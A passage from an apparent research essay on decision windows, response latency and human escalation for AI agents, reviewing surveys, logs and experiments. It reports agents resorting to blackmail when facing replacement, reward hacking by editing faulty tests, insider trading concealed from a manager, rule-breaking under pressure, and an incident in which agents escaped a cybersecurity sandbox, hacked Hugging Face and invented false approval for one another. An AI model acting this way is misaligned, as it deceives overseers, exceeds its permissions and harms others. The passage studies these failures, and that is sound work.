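The organisers then tested simple alarm rules on two of their own agents in 24 scenarios, each a month long. One agent did nothing to protect the grid, and the other searched for good actions. Both failed in every scenario. A rule that raised an alarm whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded gave valid warnings in 14 scenarios for the passive agent but only 10 for the active one. The organisers improved the rule by having it simulate the loss of each vulnerable line before the opponent attacked. This raised the passive agent's total to 21, but the active agent's only to 13.

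The passive agent's failures are easier to predict because an overload it ignores will almost certainly get worse. An active agent solves many of the problems that a simple rule would flag, so alerting a person to them wastes attention. The failures that remain are the complicated ones. As an agent gets better at its work, the situations it can't handle may therefore become harder to recognise in advance, and it may not ask for help at the right moment.

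Transfer-of-control strategies assume that the agent already knows it faces a decision and only has to choose who makes it and when. Here the agent had to anticipate the need for a decision. When the opponent removed a heavily loaded line without warning, the grid could collapse too quickly for an alarm raised afterward to help. The agent could only have helped by warning earlier that the grid wouldn't survive losing that line.

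No human took part in the competition. The operator was represented by a number that fell with each alarm, and the simulation stopped at the blackout whether or not the agent had given a warning. The results therefore measure how well agents predict their own failures, but not whether a person with 35 minutes' notice would have prevented the blackout, or how a real operator would treat an agent that usually points to the wrong area.

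### Advice from language models

The competition's agents were built from trained neural networks, rules and simulations, not language models. In 2021, Marot and colleagues expected operators to stay in charge for the foreseeable future. Published work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that operators are still in charge, and that language-model agents for power grids mostly advise people or act in simulations.

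*Grid-Agent* (2025) comes closest to controlling a grid. It combines language models with programs that calculate power flows, and it is meant to find and correct grid problems without human help. But the paper calls the system an exploration, not a "production-ready solution", and puts new reasoning methods ahead of finding the best possible action. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) presents its system as decision support for control rooms.

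The review *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes agents that interpret requests in ordinary language, look up facts about the grid, run calculation software and organise multi-step tasks. It covers planning, operations and restoring power after a blackout, and warns of failures that appear when such agents are connected to critical functions. The research cited in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) covers a similar range of tasks, from detecting anomalies to working out which power stations should run.

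There is no good public evidence that any utility lets a language model switch live equipment, though a company could do so without publishing it. The existing work fits the slower layers of the grid. A relay has to open a line before a language model could read the measurements, but an operator who has ten minutes could use an assistant. On the morning of the Spanish blackout, an assistant might have started a new risk calculation after each group of switching actions and told the operators when the result changed. It would have had time to ask them whether preventing another swing or keeping the voltage down mattered more.

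Language models may start operating equipment in people's homes before they do so in control rooms. An agent that manages a household's energy can decide when to charge a car or run a heat pump, and the occupants can usually wait for either. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (2026) describes such agents as capable but unpredictable. A single household hardly matters to the grid, but if a million agents each switched on one kilowatt in response to the same price change, demand would jump by 1,000 MW, nearly three times what Spain lost at Granada. In Spain, rooftop solar systems too small for the grid operator to observe helped raise the voltage when they disconnected. Even if each household agent asked its owner first, the jump could still happen, because no owner knows what the other households are about to do. The grid operator or the manufacturers would have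 to set limits, before the price moves, on how fast the agents' combined demand may change.

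## Where language-model agents work today and how fast they answer

In trading, card payments, network defence and power grids, fixed automation makes nearly all the decisions that must be made before a human could answer. The three views of acting without asking differ on whether language-model agents ever face such decisions. A test with a short deadline and nobody to ask resembles the agents' ordinary work if they do, but not if they mostly write code while their users watch.

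Two things have to be true for an agent to be in that position. It must be able to act before the window closes, and a person must be unable to answer by then. If *M* is the time the model needs to produce an action, and *W* and *L* are again the decision window and the human response latency, the condition is

$$M < W < L$$

Suppose the agent in the vaccine store needs 40 seconds to plan, and the pharmacist needs 20 minutes to wake up and answer. If the vaccines will spoil in 10 seconds, the agent is too slow and a simpler device has to switch on the battery. If they will last an hour, the agent has time to ask the pharmacist. The agent has to act without an answer only if the vaccines will last between 40 seconds and 20 minutes.

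### How long users will wait for an agent

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents, concentrating on 86 systems in production or pilot use. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed systems. They did both between April and November 2025.

Of the 53 respondents who said how long their agent may take to respond, 66 percent allowed minutes or longer. The most common answer was "minutes", followed by "seconds". Seventeen percent had not set a limit. The 66 percent may or may not include this group, so between a sixth and a third of the agents had to respond in less than a minute.

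A limit on response time differs from a decision window. Five of the 20 interviewed teams needed real-time responses, and two of those five were building voice agents. A caller who wants to cancel "my booking" expects a reply almost at once, but if the caller has two bookings, the agent can reply by asking which one. The deadline comes from the caller's patience, and the caller knows the answer, so even the fastest of these agents may have time for clarification, though probably not for a supervisor's approval.

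The other 15 systems could respond more slowly. In seven, people reviewed the output without time pressure. Five ran in the background, and three combined the two. One agent prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, and some systems process requests in hourly or overnight batches.

The most urgent work in the sample was probably helping engineers when a software service fails. Two teams described agents for this work. On both teams, the agent recommended a repair and an engineer carried it out, even though an outage gets more expensive by the minute. This is evidence that language models do not yet ordinarily act without asking, although it comes from only two teams.

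Other agents in the survey also had little freedom. In 68 percent of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and in 47 percent it took fewer than five.

The survey may partly reflect what agents can't yet do, because a company that needs a decision in half a second won't deploy a model that takes ten seconds. Pan and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. Only about 15 percent of respondents with deployed agents called slowness a critical obstacle, and the answers were similar when the researchers included prototypes and research systems. But a company that ruled out a language model at the start would not have filled in a survey for people who build agents. The researchers also recruited largely through their own professional networks and at events about agents, and they warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of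 how common each practice is.

### A million actions by Claude

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public programming interface, so it covers what agents did rather than what their builders said. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending an email. Claude labelled the calls.

| Feature of the tool call | Share |
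|---|---|
| The agent appears to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| A human appears to be in the loop in some way | 73% |
| The work is software engineering | nearly 50% |
| The action appears irreversible | 0.8% |

The 73 percent is an upper limit on human involvement. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was almost always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The share with human involvement also fell as the work got harder, from 87 percent for the simplest tasks to 67 percent for the most complex.

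The 0.8 percent of actions that were irreversible amount to about 8,000 in this sample. If they were as likely as other actions to lack a human in the loop, more than 2,000 of them had none. These actions were not necessarily urgent, since an email to a customer is irreversible but can usually wait until morning.

The sample consists of individual actions, so a coding agent that edits files 200 times in an afternoon appears 200 times, and a trading agent that places one order appears once. Software engineering therefore has a larger share than it would in a count of deployments.

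Anthropic also grouped similar actions and had Claude rate each group from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Agents trading cryptocurrency for profit had an average autonomy of 7.7, and agents responding to fire emergencies and giving out fire-safety information had 5.2. These two groups are the most likely in the data to include short decision windows. But Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were executed, and some of the actions it recorded were probably tests. The ratings also don't measure urgency, so a highly rated cryptocurrency agent might be racing other traders or just rebalancing a portfolio once a day.

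All of this comes from one company's models. The company also can't see what its customers do with the output, so a person may have reviewed some actions that looked unsupervised.

### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Users interrupted in about 5 percent of turns when they were new and 9 percent when they were experienced, which gives a rough idea of the scale. (A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it stops.)

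| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The first three reasons are mostly clarification, and together they are about six times as common as requests for approval. Part of the difference arises because the product makes users approve each action by default, so the model seldom has to request approval itself. Even so, many of an agent's questions evidently can't be answered with a yes or no.

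Asking is easy here because the user is usually at the keyboard. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. A user who has heard nothing for 45 minutes may well have stepped away, so human response time depends partly on how long the agent works alone before asking a question.

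These figures don't show whether Claude Code stops at the right moments and asks only necessary questions. Anthropic concedes that it may not, and only experiments can settle this.

A smaller study also suggests that people can't put everything in a briefing. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people completing 400 web tasks with an agent. Participants often left out a preference, such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted, and noticed only when the agent went against it.

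### Fewer approvals and more tools that act

Claude Code users rely less on manual approval as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt more, so they seem to be replacing approval with something closer to a veto. Some may just have changed a default setting they disliked.

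Anthropic, which sells the agent, concludes that regulators shouldn't require a human to approve every action. Its argument doesn't depend on its commercial interest. People need to be able to intervene when necessary, and a user who approves 50 file edits in a row may be less able to do so than one who watches the agent and interrupts it, though interrupting works only while the user is watching.

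*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) found a similar trend in a broader dataset of 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools all use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software, so they cover agents from many companies. Stein separates tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance. The last group grew from 27 to 65 percent of usage over the 16 months, mostly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer.

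Software development still accounted for 90 percent of downloads. Financial transactions were a small but fast-growing area, and among high-stakes tools used mainly in one country, the most popular was for placing trades. However, Stein measured usage by downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever used a tool or did so under time pressure.

Giving an agent more autonomy doesn't by itself shorten the time available for a decision. When a user switches off approvals, the agent no longer has to ask, but there may still be time for the user to answer. If the user goes to bed while the agent works through the night, nobody is reachable, but most decisions could still wait until morning.

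### Whether the model is fast enough

Language models write their output in small pieces, one after another, so an agent that reasons at length before acting takes longer to act. The available measurements differ enormously:

| System | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Small model choosing from responses it prepared earlier | about 0.33 s |
| The same model writing its response after seeing the screen | 0.57 s |
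| Web agent in Guo and colleagues' study | 12 to 13 s per step |
| Claude Code | 45 s per turn, often with many actions |

Guo's participants took about 15 seconds per step when working themselves, so their agent was barely faster than they were. An agent like that helps little in an emergency unless the person is absent.

The two fastest times come from *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each trial, a prompt specifying which of three keys to press appeared for a fraction of a second. The agent had advance notice of the prompt but not of the key.

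An ordinary screen agent repeatedly takes a screenshot, sends it to the model, and carries out the action the model writes. This loop took a median of 567 milliseconds and often produced the right key just after a 600-millisecond window had closed. Dong and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent failed because it hadn't thought ahead or because it was still writing when it needed to act.

While the screen was quiet, the researchers had the same model write a short list of conditional instructions, such as "if the prompt requests Enter, press Enter". When the prompt appeared, the model only had to name the matching instruction, and a simple program pressed the key. This took about 325 milliseconds. The model, the task and the hidden sequence of keys were identical in both conditions, so the main difference was when the model did most of its writing.

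| Window | Ordinary loop | Prepared list |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ms | 0 of 42 | 28 of 42 |
| 600 ms | 6 of 42 | 30 of 42 |
| 650 ms | 21 of 42 | 33 of 42 |
| 675 ms | 27 of 42 | 35 of 42 |

With a full second or more, both versions nearly always succeeded, and with 250 milliseconds both failed.

Two further conditions tested whether thinking ahead was enough. In one, the agent committed to a fixed series of actions beforehand. In the other, it predicted two steps, took one and planned again. In both conditions the agent still had to write during the window, and it scored zero in the 600- and 650-millisecond windows. Predicting lengthened each decision from 411 to 484 milliseconds because the model wrote more.

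The researchers also predicted how much quiet time the model would need to write the list. It usually took about 1.8 seconds, and with a margin for slow cases they expected the method to work with about 2.4 seconds or more. With half a second or one second of quiet, the method failed in all 42 trials. With two seconds it succeeded in 36, no better than the ordinary loop, and with four seconds it succeeded in all 42. This is good evidence that the time taken to write the list caused the failures.

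Preparation clearly helped only two of the six models tested. Two others needed 1.5 to 2.5 seconds just to pick an instruction, and one usually chose wrong. On 39 tasks from another benchmark, the two methods performed about equally well. Preparation did better when the possible responses were known in advance, and worse when the task took several steps or depended on something that appeared only at the last moment.

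The list could also cause wrong actions. In a version with five possible keys, a model with room for five instructions never pressed a wrong key. When it had room for seven, it often filled the spare places with a catch-all for unknown prompts, with a default key attached. It then pressed a wrong key in 15 of 42 trials. Lists with room for only one or two instructions did almost as badly, because the model wrote conditions so vague that they matched any prompt. An agent that prepares for an emergency needs a default that is harmless in emergencies it didn't foresee.

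In the experiment, the model had a few seconds to write what was in effect a briefing for itself, and nobody read it. A vaccine store can go months without an emergency, so an agent there could write its briefing in advance, and the pharmacist could correct it, for example by crossing out a refrigerator that broke down the day before. This preparation would remove both the model's delay and the pharmacist's during an emergency.

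### Trading speed for judgement

Making a model smaller or less precise also makes it faster, with some loss of quality. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off in a simulated stock market and in the fighting game Street Fighter. In the market, agents saw the same historical prices, and the fastest to respond got the best price. In both settings, conditions kept changing while the model was thinking, and its action took effect under the new conditions.

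In the game, an agent that responded 20 percent faster consistently beat its slower rivals, even with a simpler model. In the market, small models often got the situation wrong, which cancelled the gains from their speed. In both settings, results improved with speed up to a point and then got worse. A method that adjusted the model's size and numerical precision to each task raised the daily trading yield by up to 26.5 percent and the win rate in the game by up to 80 percent.

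The market simulation that Kang and colleagues call high-frequency trading uses prices recorded once a second, and the language models in it compete only with each other. Real latency races are far too fast for language models. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model traders, describes designs in which a fast component handles routine decisions and passes difficult ones to a slower one. That helps only if the difficult decisions can wait, because otherwise the slower component will answer too late.

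### Rare today, or on the way

Dong and colleagues also listed 19 response windows in everyday technology. Five are half a second or less, such as the time allowed for a double-click. Nine are between 2 and 10 seconds, and five are between 10 seconds and two minutes. In the middle group, an ordinary screen agent can act in time, but hardly anyone could answer a question from it in time. So the condition *M* < *W* < *L* already holds in ordinary computer use. But seven of those nine windows are for disappearing notifications, and missing one usually does little harm. The researchers picked the examples to illustrate a range of deadlines, so the counts don't measure how often agents meet each deadline.

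Evidence up to early 2026 suggests that agents at work rarely face short decision windows. Most agents had minutes to respond, most actions were reversible, and the people who needed quick responses were usually there to answer questions. The opposing evidence shows agents getting more freedom and more tools, but not shorter deadlines. It also shows that many agents now work while their users do something else, which makes a test in which nobody can be reached more realistic. It gives much less support for a test in which time runs out.

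Faster models could change this by lowering *M* while *L* stays about the same. Anthropic already offers a mode that makes one of its models write 2.5 times as fast. At that rate, an agent that needs 45 seconds, nearly all of it spent writing, would need about 18. It could then take on decisions with a window of half a minute, which used to be too short for it and is still too short for a person on call. Containing a network intruder may be one such decision. An employer could give these decisions to an agent because it had become fast enough to be useful, without anyone having decided that it should act alone.

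None of these datasets can show how quickly that is happening, because none records how long a decision could have waited. A company could find out from its own logs if they recorded when an agent asked each question, when the answer came and when an answer would have come too late to matter. It would also have to include the decisions on which the agent never asked, since the most urgent ones would be among them.

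## Experiments that add a way to ask or a deadline

Company logs could show how often an agent has to act without an answer, but not whether the lack of an answer makes it behave worse. To find that out, researchers have to change only one part of the agent's situation. Some have given agents a way to report problems. Others have supplied a missing answer at different points in the work or told the agent that time was short.

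If an agent stops misbehaving once it has an escalation channel, the lack of one was part of the reason it misbehaved. But the channel might not help in an emergency. Reporting a problem can help because someone answers, because the deadline is paused while someone investigates, or just because the agent can stop work without failing. If vaccines are warming and the pharmacist is asleep, nobody answers, the deadline isn't paused, and the vaccines spoil if the agent stops work.

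### A channel in the blackmail scenario

In 2025, Francesca Gomez of Wiser Human added an escalation channel to Anthropic's blackmail scenario, in which an agent faces replacement and can't reach anyone who could overrule the decision. Gomez reports in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) that the channel reduced the rate of harmful actions across ten models from 38.73 to 1.21 percent.

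This is strong evidence that the lack of a channel mattered. Blackmail was one way for the agent to try to get a decision reversed, and the channel gave it another. Retraining is also a possible remedy, since Anthropic's retrained models stopped blackmailing anyone in this scenario even without a channel.

Gomez doesn't say in the brief summary whether sending a report paused the replacement. If it did, reporting also delayed the deadline, and the result doesn't show what agents do when they can send a message but the deadline stays fixed, as it would if a refrigerator broke down.

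### Coding agents with faulty tests

Gomez printed the full wording of the channel in the 2026 study, so it is clear what was promised. The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, but the tests for nine of the problems were faulty. For example, one problem accepts any sequence of numbers with the smallest possible sum, but its test accepts only one particular sequence, so a correct solution can still fail.

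It can also cheat by making its program print the expected answers or by editing the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. Gomez counted any edit to the tests as cheating, even if the agent's program was correct.

The study tested combinations of an escalation channel, in the form of a reporting tool, and a written policy that prohibited cheating and gave examples. Eight models attempted each of the nine problems five times under every combination, for 360 runs per combination. Gomez also tested a short instruction not to cheat, without the policy or the channel.

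| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither measure | 23.6% |
| Short instruction only | 16.9% |
| Escalation channel only | 15.0% |
| Written policy only | 9.7% |
| Channel and policy | 5.3% |

The policy reduced cheating more than the channel did, but adding the channel still helped agents that already had the policy. The channel alone cut cheating to 64 percent of the rate with neither measure, and the policy alone cut it to 41 percent. If the two worked independently, together they would cut it to about 26 percent of that rate. That would be a cheating rate of 6.2 percent, close to the observed 5.3 percent.

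Agents solved 52.5 percent of the problems with both measures and 50.6 percent with neither, so combining the measures did not reduce the share solved. It also did not detectably increase cost.

The results differed considerably between models:

| Model | Neither | Policy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 31.1% | 24.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 37.8% | 8.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24.4% | 31.1% | 17.8% |
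| GPT-5.3 Codex | 22.2% | 6.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 8.9% | 0% | 0% |

The two Gemini models accounted for all 19 cases of cheating that remained under both measures. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated slightly more with either measure alone than with neither, but the differences were only two or three runs out of 45 and may be chance. With the short instruction, it cheated in 22 runs instead of 11, which is less likely to be chance. A company that adds a sentence to its prompt could therefore be wrong to assume that its model will cheat less.

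The size of the overall effect is uncertain because there were only nine problems. Without either measure, agents cheated in 2.5 percent of runs on one problem and 77.5 percent on another. Runs on the same problem therefore tend to have similar outcomes, and Gomez calculates that the 360 runs provide only about as much information as 27 independent ones. In the main analysis, the two measures together cut the odds of cheating by a factor of about nine. A more cautious analysis gives a factor of 5.6, with a plausible range from 2 to 15.

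Gomez also left out six models that had cheated in less than 8 percent of their screening runs, so the 23.6 percent rate applies only to models that are prone to cheat.

### Reports that nobody answers

No human answered the agents' reports during the runs. The tool automatically replied that the report was "queued for human review", that no further attempts were needed, and that the agent could leave its program as it was. The channel must therefore have worked without providing clarification, though it did give agents a legitimate way to stop.

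Agents that used the channel hardly ever cheated in the same run. Only two of their 154 reports came from runs with cheating, both by Gemini 3.1 Pro. All but one of the 154 reports correctly identified the fault in the test.

This is useful for agents that work while nobody is available. A coding agent that finds a faulty test at night can file a report, and a programmer can repair the test in the morning. But that works only because an unfinished program does no harm overnight.

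The effect may also come partly from how Gomez described the channel. Gomez told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests. When both measures were in place, Gomez told the agent that it must "escalate rather than proceed" if the task conflicted with the policy, and that this would not count as failing. Gomez acknowledges that the study can't separate the effect of having a channel from the effect of being told to use it.

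Agents in every condition could have mentioned the faulty test when they submitted their work. Across all 1,800 runs, they expressed concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments 44 percent of the time, but in the submitted answer only 12 percent of the time. With the channel alone, agents filed reports in 16.4 percent of runs. Adding the policy, which told them that reports were welcome, raised this to 26.4 percent.

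In the vaccine store, an agent that obeyed an instruction to escalate instead of proceeding would file a report and let the vaccines spoil. A better instruction would be to switch on the backup battery first and then report. Filing a report takes a single tool call, so the agent could do both within a short decision window. But Gomez's agents never had to act and report at the same time, so the study doesn't show whether a reporting channel would still discourage harmful actions when agents must do both.

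### When an answer loses its value

Even if somebody answers, the agent may already have done much of the work on a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly answers lose their value. The researchers ran four models more than 6,000 times in total on 84 tasks whose instructions lacked an important detail. The agents couldn't ask questions. Instead, the researchers supplied the missing detail after an agent had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent as many actions as an agent with full instructions typically needed.

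The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A missing goal means the agent doesn't know what the user wants it to produce, and a missing input means it doesn't know which data to use.

| Missing detail and type of task | Full instructions | Detail after 10% | After 30% | After 50% | After 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tasks with software tools | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 40 |
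| Input, short tasks with software tools | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, repairing code | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, repairing code | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

In the short tasks, learning the goal after 10 percent of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start. After 30 percent, only a quarter of the benefit remained, and by 90 percent there was none. Gulati and colleagues explain this with a simple bound. If *V*(0) is the value of an answer at the start and *C*(*t*) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing detail, then

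$$V(t) \le V(0)\,[1 - C(t)]$$

An agent that has misunderstood the goal may waste nearly every action. If an agent only has the wrong data, the steps that don't use that data are still good, and it may find the right data by itself.

The paper's figures only partly support its conclusion that clarifying a goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10 percent of the work, while clarifying an input keeps its value until about halfway. In the short tasks, learning the input halfway through raised the success rate from 33 to 36 percent, a difference of about one case in 28. In code repair, learning the goal after 90 percent of the expected actions still raised the success rate from 46 to 71 percent, which also contradicts the paper's general claim that an answer in the second half is worse than none.

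In a third set of tasks, simulated office work, the timing of goal information made no clear difference, because agents usually failed even with full instructions. The evidence for a steep loss from late goal information therefore comes from 18 combinations of model and task, and all of those tasks were short. Asking about the goal early is still sensible, but an agent shouldn't assume that a late answer is useless.

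Gulati's team measured time in actions rather than minutes. By this measure, an answer keeps its value if the agent pauses while it waits, although the situation may get worse. If the agent carries on, it takes many actions before a slow human reply arrives. The web agent in Guo and colleagues' study took about 12 seconds per step, so a reply after five minutes would arrive 25 steps late. The short tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the agent would already have finished.

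The earlier example with a holding action assumed that an answer was worth 20 whenever it arrived. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that pauses or does only work that doesn't depend on the answer, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but it is too optimistic for an agent that guesses and carries on.

The researchers also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions of office work each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the results for short tasks apply here, the two models that asked questions on average asked far too late for questions about goals.

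According to the paper's summary, no model asked at the best time for any kind of information, but GPT-5.2's average time for requesting inputs falls within the window the paper gives. Asking more often didn't guarantee success, since GPT-5.2 completed 3 percent of its sessions and Claude 11 percent. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may ask at better times.

### Deadlines and stated urgency

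In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and two colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, ran a well-known early experiment on pressure. They had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio for a struggling company. The manager demanded better results, and GPT-4 searched for good trades without success. It then received a tip about a merger that was not yet public. It often traded on the tip, although it had been told that this was forbidden, and hid the real reason for the trade from its manager.

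The experiment showed that a model could break a rule and lie about it without anyone telling it to. However, the pressure came from poor results, not from having to decide within minutes or seconds. Researchers have since tested stated urgency more directly, usually alongside other kinds of pressure.

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents tasks that were hard or impossible to complete within the rules. In one, a traveller had to be in Tokyo by 9 a.m., but the rules prohibited flying and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. After checking the trains, the agent decided to book a flight as an exception "given the urgency". When the researchers removed the urgent language but kept the obstacle, the agent refused and explained that no permitted route was available.

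This is one of the few comparisons that isolate urgency, but it is a single example without a measured rate. The larger results compare low with high pressure, and high pressure could include blocked routes as well as urgent messages. Under high pressure, the average share of rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 71 to 55 percent, while the share of tasks it completed rose from 61 to 69 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of rules followed fell from 69 to 47 percent. Asking GPT-4o to check its own plan for violations didn't help.

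Jiang and Tang then separated the part of the agent that makes plans from the urgent messages and failed attempts. Gemini's drop shrank from 22 to about 13 percentage points, but GPT-4o's shrank only from 17 to 15. Reducing a model's exposure to pressure may therefore help, though most of the drop remained in both models.

In the Tokyo example, the traveller had a deadline, but the agent had time to ask whether arriving on time mattered more than the ban on flying. The experiment gave it nobody to ask. Like the blackmail scenario, the example doesn't test a decision that the agent must make before a person could reply.

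*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) increased the pressure on agents in steps. Each agent had a safe tool and a forbidden one that would complete the same task, and had been warned about the harm the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always failed, and the agent then received up to 12 increasingly insistent messages. In the versions about time, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour. Other versions used different pressures, such as threats of financial loss or offers of more power for the agent.

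Across 12 models and all six kinds of pressure, agents used the forbidden tool in 46.9 percent of scenarios, compared with 18.6 percent before any pressure. The rate under pressure ranged from 10.5 percent for OpenAI's o3 to 79 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sehwag and colleagues report that every kind of pressure increased misuse. But their time-pressure versions also raised the stated consequences of delay and had managers check progress more often, so even those results don't isolate the effect of the deadline.

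The comparison has another weakness, which is that agents under pressure also had more opportunities to misbehave. An agent could choose the forbidden tool in the opening round or after any of the 12 messages, and a single use counted. GPT-4o used it in 4.7 percent of scenarios without pressure. If it had the same independent chance in each of 13 rounds, the total would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.047)^{13} \approx 0.47$$

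The observed figure was 46.1 percent. Pressure may still have affected GPT-4o, since the rounds were not independent and more than 90 percent of its misuse came immediately after a pressure message. But any message telling it to carry on might have had the same effect. A fair comparison would send 12 neutral messages to another group of agents.

The agents could send messages, but received only an acknowledgement. They could also give up, but each time they did, they received another demand to continue. GPT-4o gave up at 52 percent of the pressure levels, more often than any other model. With Gomez's channel, by contrast, agents learned that they could stop.

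Stating a deadline may also affect a model differently from running out of time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents negotiated with each other under a real time limit. They reached more deals when every turn included a general reminder to hurry than when it included the time remaining. The difference was clearest with a six-minute limit. The reminder did not state the time left, so the agents apparently had trouble adjusting their behaviour to the clock rather than reading it.

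In safety tests, changing a deadline from seven minutes to seven hours may therefore affect an agent's behavior less than changing how urgent the emails sound. An experiment on time pressure should vary the deadline and the urgency of the wording separately. The negotiation study measured deals, not misconduct, so it can't show which of them makes an agent more likely to do harm.

### A missing way out at OpenAI

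In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment of an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of four patterns that contributed to the incident, and discusses it under the heading "Difficult tasks without a safe exit". The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board, 93 percent were among those 198.

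There was no external emergency. The incident went on for days, and nobody would have suffered if the agents had stopped. Many of them already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject it unless they had found it by the intended method. They had plenty of time to ask about this but no established way to do so. A staff member could have corrected that belief in one sentence, although nobody knows whether the agents would then have stopped.

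An agent invented the only deadline that OpenAI describes in the incident. Another agent had paused after recognising that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems. The first agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute limit, and the second took this as authorisation and continued. We can't tell whether the deadline or the false approval had more influence, but the case shows that an agent waiting for permission needs a way to check who is giving it.

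Some agents refused to take part, so stopping was possible. To give models a reason to stop, OpenAI is expanding training that rewards them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This could have the same effect as Gomez's channel, but it changes the model instead of its surroundings. OpenAI's account is a retrospective explanation, not an experiment, so it can't show how much a safe exit would have prevented.

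OpenAI has also set a default for its staff, something Knight Capital's technicians lacked. People responding to one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Combinations tested so far

None of these experiments varied both the deadline and the escalation channel. The last row describes the combination that would most closely match a time-critical decision.

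| Experiment | Deadline | Channel | Briefing | If the agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's blackmail scenario | Stated, but not varied | None | A goal, with no rule for this conflict | Management's decision takes effect |
| Gomez, blackmail (2025) | Not varied in the reported comparison | With and without | Not varied in the reported comparison | Depends on what the channel promised |
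| Gomez, coding (2026) | 20 minutes in every run | With and without; automatic receipt only | With and without a policy | The program stays unfinished |
| Gulati and colleagues, supplied answers | None; timing counted in actions | No questions; answers arrive at set points | One detail missing | The task fails |
| Jiang and Tang, Tokyo example | Same arrival time, with and without urgent language | None | A rule against flying | The traveller arrives late |
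| Sehwag and colleagues | Tightened in steps, along with other pressures | Messages acknowledged but not answered | A warning against the forbidden tool | A more insistent message arrives |
| *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* | Real time limits, with different reminders | No overseer involved | Reminders about time only | No deal |
| Not tested in any of these studies | Varied from too short for a human reply to long enough | With and without | With and without | Somebody else comes to harm |
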